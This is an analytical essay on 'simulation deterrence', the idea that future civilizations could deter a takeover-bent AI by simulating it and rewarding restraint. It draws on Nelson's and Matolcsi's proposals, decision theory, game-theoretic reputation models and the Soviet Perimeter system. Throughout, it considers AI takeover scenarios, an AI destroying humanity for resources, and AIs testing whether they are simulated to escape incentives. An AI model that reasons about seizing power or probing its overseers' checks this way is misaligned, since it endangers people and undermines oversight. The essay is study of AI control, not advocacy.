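# Can a Future Civilization Build a Reputation with AIs That Cannot Observe It?

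## Simulation deterrence and why the AIs it targets see nothing

Simulation deterrence is a proposed way of influencing an AI that humans can no longer control. The aim is to make the AI think it probably lives in a simulation whose makers will reward or penalize it for how it treats the people there. An AI that cannot rule this out has a selfish reason to treat people well, even if its world is real. People who write about the risks of advanced AI have discussed the proposal since 2007, and a philosopher had already analyzed a similar idea involving a human villain.

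The simulators in these proposals are humanity's own descendants, or beings much like them. Nobody knows whether humans will keep control of advanced AI. In some possible histories they do (a won world), and in others an AI takes over (a lost world). A civilization in a won world could use a little of its wealth to simulate AIs on the brink of a takeover, watch what they do, and reward those that spare their humans. Its own people are already safe. It hopes to help people in lost worlds, which it cannot reach, and the AI that decides whether those people live cannot see the civilization at all.

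That AI will therefore never find out whether the civilization keeps its word. We usually trust a promise because of the promiser's track record, and a reputation in the standard sense is what others expect of someone based on past conduct they have observed. Here the AI can't observe the record, so the question is whether keeping the promise can still create credibility, and if so, how.

### From Nelson's promise to Matolcsi's planets

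Rolf Nelson posted the first explicit version of simulation deterrence in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. He imagined two futures. In one, people build a friendly AI in 2040 and all is well. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to do a certain calculation to 400 decimal places. It is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware for this, which would kill everyone as a side effect.

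Nelson then made a public promise. If the friendly AI came first, he would ask it, in about 2050, to build a copy of the rogue AI that might have been, with the same beliefs, goal and inputs, and he would run the copy up to the moment of decision. If the copy moved to destroy humanity, he would shut it down before it could finish its calculation. If it rewrote itself to be friendly and found a harmless way to do the calculation, he would let it finish. The rogue AI of 2040 has read the internet, so it knows about the promise, and it cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy. Nelson thought the chance of success was low but not zero.

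This scenario depends heavily on the AI's goal being finite. A calculation that an AI completes inside a simulation is just as complete as one it does outside, so the simulator can use some computer time to grant or deny the AI everything it wants.

*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) quotes a second promise that Nelson added. After victory he would ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best in 2007, and would then act as if he had made that one. On his blog he widened this into an "Open Promise", which he would keep only if doing so took no more than about a hundred-thousandth of the resources then available. An AI facing the Open Promise cannot see the terms of the deal, let alone any evidence that someone has kept it.

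*Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a December entry on the same blog, acknowledges the philosopher Adam Elga as a predecessor. Elga had described a Dr. Evil who learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Dr. Evil cannot tell which of the two he is. Elga concluded in 2004 that Dr. Evil should surrender, though he was "not entirely comfortable" with the result. Nick Bostrom later called the AI version "anthropic capture". *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) describes Bostrom's case as an AI with easily satisfied goals that thinks it may well be in a simulation and so behaves in the way it expects its simulators to reward.

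Requiring the AI to have modest goals is a serious restriction. An AI that wants as much of the universe as it can get, such as the stock example of one that makes paperclips without limit, may not care about paperclips that exist only in a simulation. It could reason that it should take everything if its world is real, and that nothing it does matters if its world is simulated.

David Matolcsi's 2024 version addresses this difficulty by rewarding the AI outside the simulation. In it, a future civilization simulates many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. The simulations are detailed enough to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over a world and has not yet had time to build anything cleverer. After a takeover, the simulators look for what Matolcsi calls the approved behavior. The AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, otherwise leave the humans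 alone, and rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. An AI that does this gets ten planets in the real universe, to use more or less as it likes. One that harms the humans, or starts testing whether its world is a simulation before it has rewritten itself, gets at most a server to run on.

The figure of ten is illustrative. Matolcsi would reduce it in proportion to the number of people an AI killed while taking power, but he would still give two planets to an AI that left only some humans alive and free. Humans in won worlds would give up planets so that humans in lost worlds could keep one, and he openly says that the scheme involves no trick.

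### Who can observe whom

The proposal involves four kinds of agent, and they do not see the same things.

| Agent | What it can observe | What its choice settles |
|---|---|---|
| Civilization in a won world | Its own simulations and how each simulated AI behaves; nothing of any lost world | Whether the simulated AIs get what it announced |
| Simulated AI | What looks like an ordinary world on the eve of a takeover; the truth only after it has chosen | The fate of simulated humans, and its own reward |
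| AI in a lost world | A real world that looks the same; never the civilization | Whether real humans live |
| Later AIs in the won world | The civilization's record of paying or not paying | Nothing in any lost world |

Only the choice of the AI in the lost world saves anyone who would otherwise die. The simulated AI eventually learns whether its simulators honor the policy by giving a defeated AI (one in their power) the reward or penalty they announced, even though doing so uses resources they could have kept. But it learns this after it has acted, and nobody in a lost world hears about it. Later AIs in the won world are best placed to judge, and they might conclude from the whole record of rewards and penalties that this civilization keeps its word. That could be useful to the civilization in many ways, but these are not the AIs the scheme is meant to influence.

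No better design could show these AIs evidence of past payments, because the scheme works only if an AI in a lost world can't tell whether it is simulated. If the simulators placed a convincing record of past payments inside each simulation, the AI in a lost world would look for such a record, find none, and conclude that its world was real. It would then lose the doubt that was supposed to restrain it. Any evidence that reaches a simulated AI must therefore be evidence that the lost-world AI could equally well have.

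Waiting doesn't let the AI check whether the promise is kept, either. If an AI in a lost world spares its humans, no simulator appears to congratulate it. As it spreads through space, it should become more and more confident that its world is real, since simulators are unlikely to fake so much of a universe. Matolcsi expects this, so he wants the AI to commit itself early, while it is still unsure.

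The AI can still read the promise itself. Turchin, whose text addresses future AIs directly, assumes that any AI interested in improving itself will read what humans have written about AI, and both Nelson and Matolcsi published their proposals partly so that an AI would find them. But a promise is easy to make, and the AI would read the same words whether the civilization later kept the promise in full or forgot it.

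### How much trust the AI needs

A small calculation shows how much hangs on this. Let *p* be the probability that the AI assigns to living in a simulation, and let *h*, the honor rate, be the probability it assigns to its simulators honoring the announced policy. A policy here is a rule for what an agent does in each situation it might face, such as "pay ten planets to every simulated AI that spares Earth". Suppose that sparing Earth costs the AI one planet if its world is real and nothing if it is simulated. The AI then spares Earth if

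*p* × *h* × 10 > (1 − *p*) × 1.

At *p* = 0.5 the honor rate must exceed 0.1, so the AI may find it worthwhile to behave even if it thinks the simulators are very unreliable. At *p* = 0.1 the honor rate must exceed 0.9. At *p* = 0.05 it would have to exceed 1.9, which is impossible for a probability. With these payoffs, even a perfectly trusted civilization can't give the AI enough reason to behave if *p* is below 1/11, or about 0.09.

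A bigger reward can make up for less trust. With 100 planets on offer, an AI at *p* = 0.05 needs an honor rate *h* of only a little over 0.19. But the civilization would then have ten times as much to gain by breaking its promise, and an AI that thinks about its simulators' motives may lower *h* for that reason.

More simulations raise *p*. Suppose an AI thinks humans have a one in ten chance of winning, and spreads its belief evenly over all the copies of itself that it might be, weighting each by the probability of the world that contains it. (Philosophers dispute whether this method is legitimate.) If the world where humans win runs one simulation of the AI, then *p* is 0.1 and the AI needs to be more than 90 percent sure of being rewarded. If that world runs nine, *p* rises to 0.5 and the AI needs to be only a little more than 10 percent sure. At ten planets per simulation, the civilization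 may have to give up 90 planets, which is a small amount for a civilization that owns galaxies.

The AI cannot see the simulations either, though. It has only the civilization's word that there will be nine of them. The easiest way to break the promise is to build no simulations, in which case no AI is cheated, and the AI in a lost world just had less reason to worry than it thought. Doubt about the civilization's good faith therefore lowers *p* as well as *h*. Turchin's criticism of Nelson is about *p*: the rogue AI may doubt that Nelson will have a friendly AI at his disposal in 2050, that this AI could model the rogue AI, or that anyone will ever build a friendly AI. The running example holds *p* fixed to isolate the further doubt about whether simulators who exist will reward the AI as promised.

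The formula also works only if the AI values resources outside the simulation, since otherwise ten real planets are no reward. The AI must place no value on simulated planets themselves, since the formula counts sparing a simulated Earth as no loss. Two planets must be worth twice as much to it as one, which would be false of an AI with a finite task. And it must give up only about one planet's worth of resources by sparing the real Earth. Matolcsi concedes that it could lose far more, because an AI in a hurry might want to strip the planet to launch its first probes, and Toby Ord estimates that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach. Matolcsi proposes a larger reward in response, since three galaxies are still a minute fraction of what a victorious civilization would own.

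The AI also has to take the possibility of simulation seriously, and Nelson's blog lists reasons it might not. It may destroy the world before it considers this. Its builders, sure that their own world is real, may have programmed that belief into it as an axiom, or an evolutionary process may have had much the same effect because ignoring the possibility was useful. It may have goals that refer explicitly to things outside any simulation, or a standing rule against letting anyone manipulate it. There may also be other simulators with different purposes. An AI that expects them has a lower *h*, because they never adopted the policy and will not honor it.

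The blog contains an earlier and much more favorable calculation. Nelson considers a version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that maximizes reward, and supposes that a coin toss decides between a builder who will make a friendly AI and one who will make AIXI by mistake. If AIXI takes over, it can expect a reward of 1 if it ignores human interests and 0.999 if it leaves people reasonable autonomy. If the friendly AI is built instead, it will simulate AIXI and cut off all reward if the simulated AIXI misbehaves. AIXI therefore does better by behaving if it puts the probability that it is in the simulation above 0.001. The threshold is so low because AIXI gives up only a thousandth of its reward by behaving outside the simulation, but loses all of it by misbehaving inside.

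Nelson says this result holds only if AIXI can predict what the friendly AI will do, a condition that bears directly on *h*. The version of AIXI in his example assumes that any future it cannot compute would give it zero reward forever. So if the friendly AI is too complicated for it to predict, it ignores the possibility that it is in a simulation and acts as if its world were real. Few AIs would be designed to be this pessimistic. But already in 2007, the plan needed an AI that could work out how its simulators would behave, as well as simulators that were powerful and well-meaning.

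### Penalties in place of rewards

The same formula covers penalties, such as cutting off reward. The ten planets become *L*, the value the AI places on what it would lose if its simulators punished it, and the AI spares Earth if *p* × *h* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × 1. An AI that values its own survival at ten planets and expects the simulators to shut it down for harming people faces the same thresholds as before.

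Habdank reaches a condition of this form from a different starting point. His "Simulation Theology" is a worldview that developers would teach an AI, in which a being outside our universe simulates it to gather training data from human lives. An AI gives this worldview probability *p* and considers a harmful plan with expected gain *G*. If the plan has probability *q* of provoking the being to intervene or end the simulation, and the AI values the simulation's continuation at *L*, then the plan is irrational whenever *pqL* > *G*. With *G* = (1 − *p*) × 1 and *q* in the role of *h*, this is the running example. Habdank concludes that the deterrent scales with *p*, so it has no effect on an AI that does not believe in the simulators.

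Shutting down a program uses far less of a civilization's resources than handing over planets, so a penalty might be easier to believe in than a reward. But a penalty influences fewer AIs. An AI that cares about its own continuation, or about finishing a calculation, loses something when the simulation stops. One that only wants real paperclips loses nothing, because the simulation never contained any. Penalties also raise moral objections. Matolcsi wants every AI the simulators create to end up glad that it existed, including those that misbehave. And some AIs might ignore threats as a matter of policy.

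Whichever form the incentive takes, *h* multiplies it. Suppose the simulations are convincing, *p* is 0.1, and the civilization has the ten planets to give. The AI in the lost world still needs to be more than 90 percent sure that people it will never meet will hand over the planets, and it will never see them do so. An AI that sees no record might still assign a higher *h* because of what it knows about humans or its ability to predict them. A precommitment might also raise *h* by binding the civilization beforehand to give the planets even if it would later prefer not to, if one generation can bind another at all.

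### Four decision theories and two boxes

How people judge these answers depends heavily on whether they think it can be rational to act for the sake of someone else's prediction of the act. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969 (*Causal Decision Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). You face two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take it alone, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), she has been right 99 percent of the time.

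According to *causal decision theory*, you should judge an act by what it causes. The predictor has already acted, so nothing you do now changes what is in the box. Whatever it holds, taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 richer than taking one, so you should take both. Defenders of the theory admit that people who reason this way usually get $1,000 while others get a million, but reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can also agree that it would have been wise to bind yourself to take one box before the prediction, because that would have caused the predictor to put the million in the box.

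*Evidential decision theory* instead recommends the act that would be the best news. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that the money is in it. With a 99 percent accurate predictor, you can expect $990,000 if you take one box and $11,000 if you take both, so the theory recommends taking one. With these sums, it does so whenever the predictor is more than 50.05 percent accurate.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose *functional decision theory*, on which you treat your decision as the output of a procedure that may be running, or represented, in more than one place, and choose the output that would lead to the best outcome. The predictor's model of you works through the same reasoning you do, like a second calculator working out the same sum. If your reasoning ends in "one box", so did the model's, and the box is full. Functional decision theory therefore agrees with evidential decision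 theory here, but the two disagree when a correlation does not come from anyone's reasoning. Suppose a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard form of evidential decision theory, you should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion. On functional decision theory, you should smoke if you want to, because the lesion does not model anyone's decisions.

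Wei Dai introduced *updateless decision theory* in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Unlike the other theories, it evaluates whole policies instead of single acts. The LessWrong entry on *updateless decision theory* defines the best agent as the one with the best mapping from observations to actions, judged by the beliefs it held before observing anything. An updateless agent also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but it differs from the other agents in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads she asks you for $100. On tails she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have paid on heads. If the coin lands heads, then under both causal and evidential decision theory you should refuse, since you now know that the $10,000 is not coming. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth $4,950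 on average and a policy of refusing was worth nothing.

Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of dispute over Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus. He sides with causal decision theory for any predictor that could exist today, but his argument about nearly perfect predictors matters a good deal for simulation deterrence. He argues that such a predictor would have to simulate your thoughts, and that if a simulated mind can be conscious, you cannot tell whether you are the real chooser or the simulated one. Even causal decision theory then recommends taking one box, because the simulated chooser's decision causes the predictor to fill it.

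An AI on the brink of a takeover is in a similar position. If it is simulated, sparing Earth causes its simulators to hand over planets, provided they are the sort who keep such bargains. The formula therefore applies to it without an exotic theory of rationality, and an ordinary causal reasoner with a high enough *p* and *h* will spare Earth. The civilization's side of the bargain is harder to justify in causal terms, because handing over the planets has no effect in a lost world. A civilization that has won is rather like someone who sees the coin come up heads. It has to give something up now, and the benefit, if there is any, lies in a course of history that is not its own.

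## How reputation works when others can see the record

Economists worked out how past conduct can make a threat or a promise credible by starting from a puzzle in which past conduct seems not to matter. *The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) describes a company with branches in a series of towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens one, the chain store can fight, for instance by cutting prices until both lose money, or give way and share the market. Each rival knows what happened in the earlier towns, and everyone knows how many towns there are.

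*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) gives the game simple payoffs. A rival gets 0 if it stays out, *b* if it enters and the store gives way, and *b* − 1 if it enters and the store fights, where *b* is between 0 and 1. So a rival gains from entering only if a fight is unlikely enough. The store gets 0 for giving way, −1 for fighting, and some amount *a* greater than 1 whenever a rival stays out. Fighting once is therefore worthwhile for the store if it keeps even one later rival away.

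Suppose only one town is left. A fight there would lose the store 1 and deter nobody, since no later rivals remain. The store will therefore give way, and the rival, knowing this, will enter. In the town before, a fight would be worthwhile only if it kept the last rival out. But the last rival will enter regardless, so the store gives way in that town too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Every rival enters, and the store never carries out its threat.

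The store could still announce a plan to fight. If every rival believed it and stayed out, the plan would cost the store nothing, and neither side would have a reason to change course. Kreps and Wilson reject this outcome because the store would abandon its plan as soon as a rival entered.

The argument takes no account of what the store has already done. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that, under it, a rival that has watched the store fight every earlier rival should still expect it to give way. In *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) asks what the 101st of 1,000 rivals should do if the first hundred all entered and the store fought them all. By then the theory has wrongly predicted a hundred times in a row that the store would give way. Selten also did not believe that people would play as the theory predicts. In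 an earlier working paper, Selten (1974) concluded that explaining their behavior seemed to require a theory of limited rationality.

A civilization that rewarded simulated AIs one after another could have the same problem even if all of them could watch. After the last simulation, it would have no later AI to impress, so if it cared only about keeping its planets, it would not give any to the last AI. The last AI would foresee this and misbehave. The civilization would then have no reason to reward the AI before it, so that AI would misbehave too, and so on back to the first.

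### A small doubt restores the threat

In 1982 two pairs of economists solved this problem while keeping everyone fully rational. They dropped the assumption that the rivals know what kind of store they face. The rivals now see a small chance that the store is tough, meaning that it prefers fighting to giving way (Kreps and Wilson) or follows a fixed rule of fighting every entrant (Milgrom and Roberts). An ordinary store, with the payoffs above, can then fight to pass for a tough one.

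Let *t* be the probability that a rival assigns to the store being tough. The last rival knows that an ordinary store will give way, so it expects a fight with probability *t*. Its expected payoff from entering is *b* − *t*, so it stays out if *t* is greater than *b*.

With two rivals left, an ordinary store may gain by fighting the first, because the last rival will see it. Suppose *t* is below *b*. In the only stable outcome, an ordinary store fights just often enough that a fight raises the last rival's belief that the store is tough to exactly *b*, where that rival is indifferent between entering and staying out. If an ordinary store always fought, a fight would reveal nothing, since both kinds of store would fight. The last rival would enter anyway, and the store would have wasted its money. If an ordinary store never fought, a fight would prove that the store was tough and keep the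 last rival out, so an ordinary store would do better by fighting.

This fixes the overall chance of a fight, *F*. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the belief after a fight is *t*/*F*. Setting this equal to *b* gives *F* = *t*/*b*. A rival stays out when the chance of a fight is greater than *b*, so the second-to-last rival stays out if *t*/*b* > *b*, or *t* > *b*². Each earlier town adds another factor of *b*. With *n* rivals left, the next one stays out if

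*t* > *bⁿ*.

In Kreps and Wilson's own example, *b* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.1. The thresholds for the last four rivals, counting back from the end, are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. A belief of 0.1 exceeds only 0.0625, so rivals stay out as long as four or more remain. Out of twenty rivals, the first seventeen never open a shop, although each thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the store would rather not fight.

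With three rivals left, the next one enters. An ordinary store then fights with probability one third, which makes the overall chance of a fight 0.4. If the store gives way, everyone learns that it is ordinary, and the last two rivals also enter. If it fights, the probability they assign to its being tough rises to 0.25.

Even a much smaller doubt can keep rivals out. Kreps and Wilson calculate that rivals who see only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store is tough will still stay out when more than ten towns remain. Milgrom and Roberts show that only a limited number of rivals would ever test a store that always fights, however many towns there are. If every rival could earn at least three quarters as much elsewhere as it would from entering unopposed, at most four would enter when the initial chance that the store follows a fixed rule of fighting is about one in a thousand, and at most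 fourteen when it is about one in a billion.

Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the observation that reputation can deter rivals even when they all know the store is ordinary, as long as they are unsure whether the others know it. The store may then fight to preserve that uncertainty, and a rival that expects this stays away.

All this depends on rivals starting with the right kind of doubt about the store. Wolitzky notes that a small chance that the store always gives way would change nothing. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a clever choice of initial uncertainty could produce almost any result, and they admitted that game theory offers no way to choose it. This worry is modest when rivals can watch the store and correct their first impressions, but much larger when they cannot.

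### The same game with the record hidden

Suppose now that no rival can find out what happened in any other town. Each still knows the payoffs, its own place in line and the one in ten chance that the store is tough. Under Bayes' rule, a rival's belief changes only when it observes something that is more or less likely if the store is tough than if it isn't. The rival can't observe fights in other towns, so its belief that the store is tough stays at 0.1 however many rivals the store has fought.

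An ordinary store knows this and always gives way, since fighting would cost it 1 and change no later rival's mind. The overall chance of a fight falls to *t* in every town, and the threshold becomes *b*. With *b* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.1, all twenty rivals enter. The table gives the chance of a fight in each case for a rival with a belief of 0.1. A rival enters if that chance is below 0.5.

| Rivals left, including this one | Chance of a fight, record visible | Chance of a fight, record hidden |
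|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the record is hidden, every rival is in the same position as the last one. Kreps and Wilson find the same threshold for a store that hardly cares about the future. If an ordinary store values a payoff in the next town at less than 1/(*a* + 1) of the same payoff now, it gives way the first time a rival enters, and rivals enter whenever *t* is below *b*.

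In this example, a visible record deters rivals mostly without adding to their evidence about the store. When the record is visible, nobody enters the first seventeen towns, so there are no fights to see and the rivals' belief stays at 0.1, just as it does when the record is hidden. The rivals in those towns act differently in the two games, despite having the same evidence, because an ordinary store has a reason to fight only if later rivals would find out.

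A hidden record weakens an agent's reputation because observers can't learn from what the agent has done and can't count on its wish to impress the next observer.

The civilization in a won world is in the store's position. Handing over planets is its equivalent of a fight, a costly act whose purpose is to influence others. Let *t* now be the probability an AI assigns to its simulators being the kind who would pay in any case, perhaps because they care about keeping their word. Let *r* be the probability that any other kind of simulator would pay. The honor rate is then

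*h* = *t* + (1 − *t*) × *r*.

If the AIs could see the record, *r* might be close to 1 even for a selfish civilization, and repeated payments could raise *t*. An AI that cannot see the record has no such reason to expect payment from a selfish civilization. If it knows of no other motive for paying, *r* is 0 and *h* equals *t*, the AI's initial opinion.

In the running example, an AI that puts its chance of being simulated at 0.1 spares Earth only if *h* is greater than 0.9. Let *t* be 0.1, as it was for the store. After a civilization has given away ten thousand planets to reward a thousand simulated AIs, the next AI still sets *h* at 0.1, just as the first did.

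An AI that cannot see the record may still behave well. If it puts its chance of being simulated at 0.5, it needs an *h* of only a little over 0.1, so it would spare Earth if it started with a *t* of 0.2. But it would do so even if the civilization had never paid anyone, so the payments would not be the reason for its choice.

The civilization may also have motives unrelated to AIs in lost worlds, such as wanting later AIs in its own world to trust it. An AI in a lost world that considered this could reasonably raise *r*. It might do the same if it believed that civilizations bind themselves in advance, or if it took one civilization's conduct as evidence about others. In each case it would be reasoning about what such a civilization is likely to do, and the civilization's actual payments would still not reach it.

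### What a patient player gains from being watched

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a much more general result than the 1982 models, which describe particular games with particular doubts. One long-lived player meets a series of opponents who each play once and observe all previous play. Suppose the long-lived player would most like to commit publicly to some fixed course of action, such as always fighting. If the opponents assign any positive probability to its being a player that always acts this way, then a patient enough player can expect to do almost as well as if it could commit. This is true in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every combination of strategies in which nobody could gain by changing only their own.

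Wolitzky gives a short proof, and its main step is easy to apply to the planets. Suppose a civilization always pays, and every AI sees every payment. Whenever the AIs had thought payment less than 90 percent likely, seeing it happen multiplies their belief in the always-paying kind of civilization by more than 1/0.9. That belief can never exceed 1, so this can happen only a limited number of times. If the belief starts at 0.1, the limit is

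log 0.1 / log 0.9 ≈ 21.9,

or 21 payments. However long the civilization continued, no more than 21 of its payments could follow a moment when the AIs put the chance of payment below 0.9. At ten planets each, that is 210 planets to earn a level of trust that ten thousand planets could not buy from AIs that see nothing.

The AIs need not believe that the civilization is incapable of breaking its word. They might think it is selfish and pays only to protect its reputation. As Wolitzky points out, consistent conduct persuades observers that it will continue, and the theorem requires only that expectation.

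Levine and Fudenberg add the qualification that when players move one after another, opponents may be unable to tell two strategies apart because the moves that would distinguish them never occur. Someone who never eats at a restaurant, for example, does not learn how good its food is. Rewards raise the same problem, because a civilization that has promised planets for good behavior has nothing to hand over until some AI behaves well. If every AI doubts the promise and misbehaves, an honest civilization and a dishonest one will have identical records.

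Even when the full record is visible, a reputation for rewarding good behavior may be harder to start than one for punishing bad behavior. A rival that doubts a chain store's threat to punish entry will enter the market, which gives the store a chance to carry out the threat. But if AIs doubt that good behavior will be rewarded, they have less reason to behave well, and there may be no good behavior to reward unless some AIs behave well for other reasons.

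### How little observation is enough

Few real observers see the whole record. Pei (2022, *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*) notes that eBay showed how many good and bad ratings a seller had received in the previous six months, but not their order. In his model, each customer sees only how often the seller took each action in the last *K* periods and does not know how long the seller has been in business. Earlier theorems required customers to see the full history or a long enough part of it. Pei shows that a patient seller can secure nearly the full benefit of commitment in every equilibrium as long as *K* is at least 1.

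This result applies to a limited class of games, in which the seller gives up less by working hard when customers trust it than when they don't. Such a seller never finds it worthwhile to lose a good reputation by cheating and then rebuild it. If it was willing to work hard to win back customers who distrusted it, it has even more reason to work hard for customers who trust it. It therefore cheats at most once while its recent record is clean, so customers who see a clean record can safely trust it.

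A longer memory can even be worse for customers, because a single lapse looks less serious in a longer record. If they see one lapse in the last hundred periods, they may conclude that the chance of a lapse today is only about one in a hundred and buy anyway. The seller can then get away with cheating once every hundred periods.

In other games, reputation does less to prevent cheating. Wolitzky describes work by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz on games in which the temptation to cheat grows with the other side's trust. In these games, a player whose record is clean as far back as others can remember always cheats, then slowly wins back trust, and then cheats again.

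Noise in the record also does lasting damage, but slowly. Wolitzky reports that a patient player can still secure most of the benefit of commitment when opponents see only imperfect signs of what it did. But he also presents a 2004 theorem by Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson, which shows that under such conditions an ordinary player's reputation eventually disappears. After a long good run, observers put a single bad sign down to chance. The player takes advantage of this now and then, and over a long enough time its lapses show observers what kind of player it is. This decline doesn't happen if there is always a small chance that the player will be replaced by one of a different character, because observers then never become certain which kind they are dealing with. The character of a civilization that lasts for millions of years might well change in this way.

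A more serious problem arises when the party being judged controls the record. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) studies a firm that can cheaply erase evidence of its own bad behavior. Customers can then judge it only by the length of its good record, so trust builds slowly, and the firm can lose almost all the benefit of a good name. Publicly committing to be honest and never erase anything does not solve the problem if customers even slightly doubt that the firm will keep the commitment.

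Simulators have far more control than this, because they create everything a simulated AI sees. They could invent an entire history of generous payments, and they benefit if the AI believes it, so a careful AI would have little reason to trust such a record.

The nearest match to the AI's situation is a game in which the record disappears. In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025), young agents deal with established ones, and their behavior can affect how others treat them once they are established themselves. Some agents are honest by nature, and the rest cooperate only if it benefits them. If a rule always clears the young agents' records, all the self-interested agents defect. Pei's customers may see only the seller's last action, and that can be enough to make self-interested sellers behave well reliably, but this good conduct can disappear when observers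 see nothing.

Observers may also learn about a player from sources other than its conduct. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds outside news to the chain store game after each town, which gives some indication of whether the store is tough. An ordinary store can still fight to improve its reputation, but the news tends to reduce that reputation over time. In a long game, the store can keep rivals out from the start, however low its initial reputation, only if the cost of a fight is below a certain threshold; above it, even a store with unlimited patience cannot do so.

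The outcome approaches that of the 1982 models as the news becomes uninformative, and Selten's as the news becomes perfectly revealing. An ordinary store benefits from being watched only as long as its rivals can't learn what it is like by other means. An AI in a lost world can't watch the civilization, but it may know a great deal about the humans from whom the civilization would descend. If that knowledge leads the AI to expect the civilization to keep the planets, generosity it can't see won't change that expectation.

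## Whether an unseen commitment can deter

A commitment can make a threat or a promise credible without a track record. If a chain store signed a contract that forced it to fight, and showed the contract to its first rival, that rival would stay out even though the store had never fought anyone. A civilization that binds itself to hand over the planets, instead of relying on a track record, still has the problem that the AI in a lost world can see neither the commitment nor the handover.

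On the standard account, a commitment can't deter someone who doesn't know about it. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a man who wants to buy a house for $16,000, although it is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows this and holds out for more. The man then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 with the forfeit, so he would rather lose the house. A seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or find another buyer, but one who doesn't may still insist on $19,000. The man then has to give up a house he would gladly have bought at that price without the bet.

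The man could pretend to have made a bet. Schelling's reason for actually making one is that a true statement is usually easier to prove than a false one. That advantage disappears if the other side can't check, so a real commitment would influence an AI in a lost world no more than a bluff would.

An unseen commitment to reward may also take more resources than an unseen commitment to punish. Schelling points out that someone whose threat succeeds never has to carry it out. But a promised reward is due when the other side behaves well. A civilization that had made such a promise would have to give ten planets to every simulated AI that spared its humans, including any that would have spared them anyway.

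Schelling adds that people can protect themselves from threats by becoming impossible to reach. A kidnapper can't expect a ransom if he can't get a message to the family, so a law that locked up the victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred might make the crime unprofitable (Schelling concedes this may be impractical). An AI in a lost world is similarly out of reach of any commitment made after its takeover.

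### A secret doomsday machine

Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) satirizes this problem. After a rogue American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union, the Soviet ambassador reveals that his country has a doomsday machine that will respond to any nuclear attack by covering the Earth in a deadly radioactive cloud, and that nobody can switch it off. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, objects that such a machine is pointless if its owners keep it secret, and the ambassador replies that the Soviet premier was going to announce it on Monday.

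*The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) recounts that twenty years after the film, the Soviet Union put a real system, code-named Perimeter, into operation. It was meant to ensure that the country could strike back even if an attack killed its leaders. American intelligence tracked a November 1984 exercise of the system, in which the Soviets fired two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart, but it looked like an ordinary test. Blair (1993) publicly revealed what the exercise had been in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*. Western analysts learned about the system only as the Cold War thawed, according to a book review that Slate quotes.

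The journalist Nicholas Thompson described Perimeter in a radio interview published by KPBS (2009). In a crisis, someone in the defense ministry had to turn it on. It then looked for evidence of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found any, it tested its links to the ministry, and if those still worked, it shut itself off. If they didn't, authority to launch passed to a junior official in a bunker. Blair, however, wrote that the system could launch thousands of warheads automatically. The difference matters because an official could refuse to launch, which makes the system Thompson described a weaker commitment.

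The Soviets told neither the Americans nor their own arms negotiators about the system. Thompson attributes this secrecy partly to habit and partly to fear that the Americans would find a way to disable or trick the system. But he also thinks its main purpose was to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves. If their radar seemed to show incoming missiles, they might have had ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate, even though the radar might have detected a flock of geese. Leaders who knew that the country could retaliate after their deaths could wait and see.

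The interviewer, Guy Raz, found this hard to believe because the United States had publicized its own planned missile defenses as a deterrent. Thompson replied that the Soviets thought very differently about deterrence. The Americans kept a command plane in the air throughout the Cold War so they could retaliate after losing Washington, and made sure the Soviets knew about it.

If Thompson is right, Perimeter was useful because of its effect on people who knew about it. George Shultz, the secretary of state when it went into service, didn't know. If he expected the Soviets to retaliate after a surprise attack, he would have had the same grounds for expecting it if Perimeter had never existed. A civilization that bound itself to reward simulated AIs might likewise benefit at home, but an AI in a lost world, like Shultz, would have the same grounds for its expectations whether or not the commitment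 existed.

### How much of a commitment others must see

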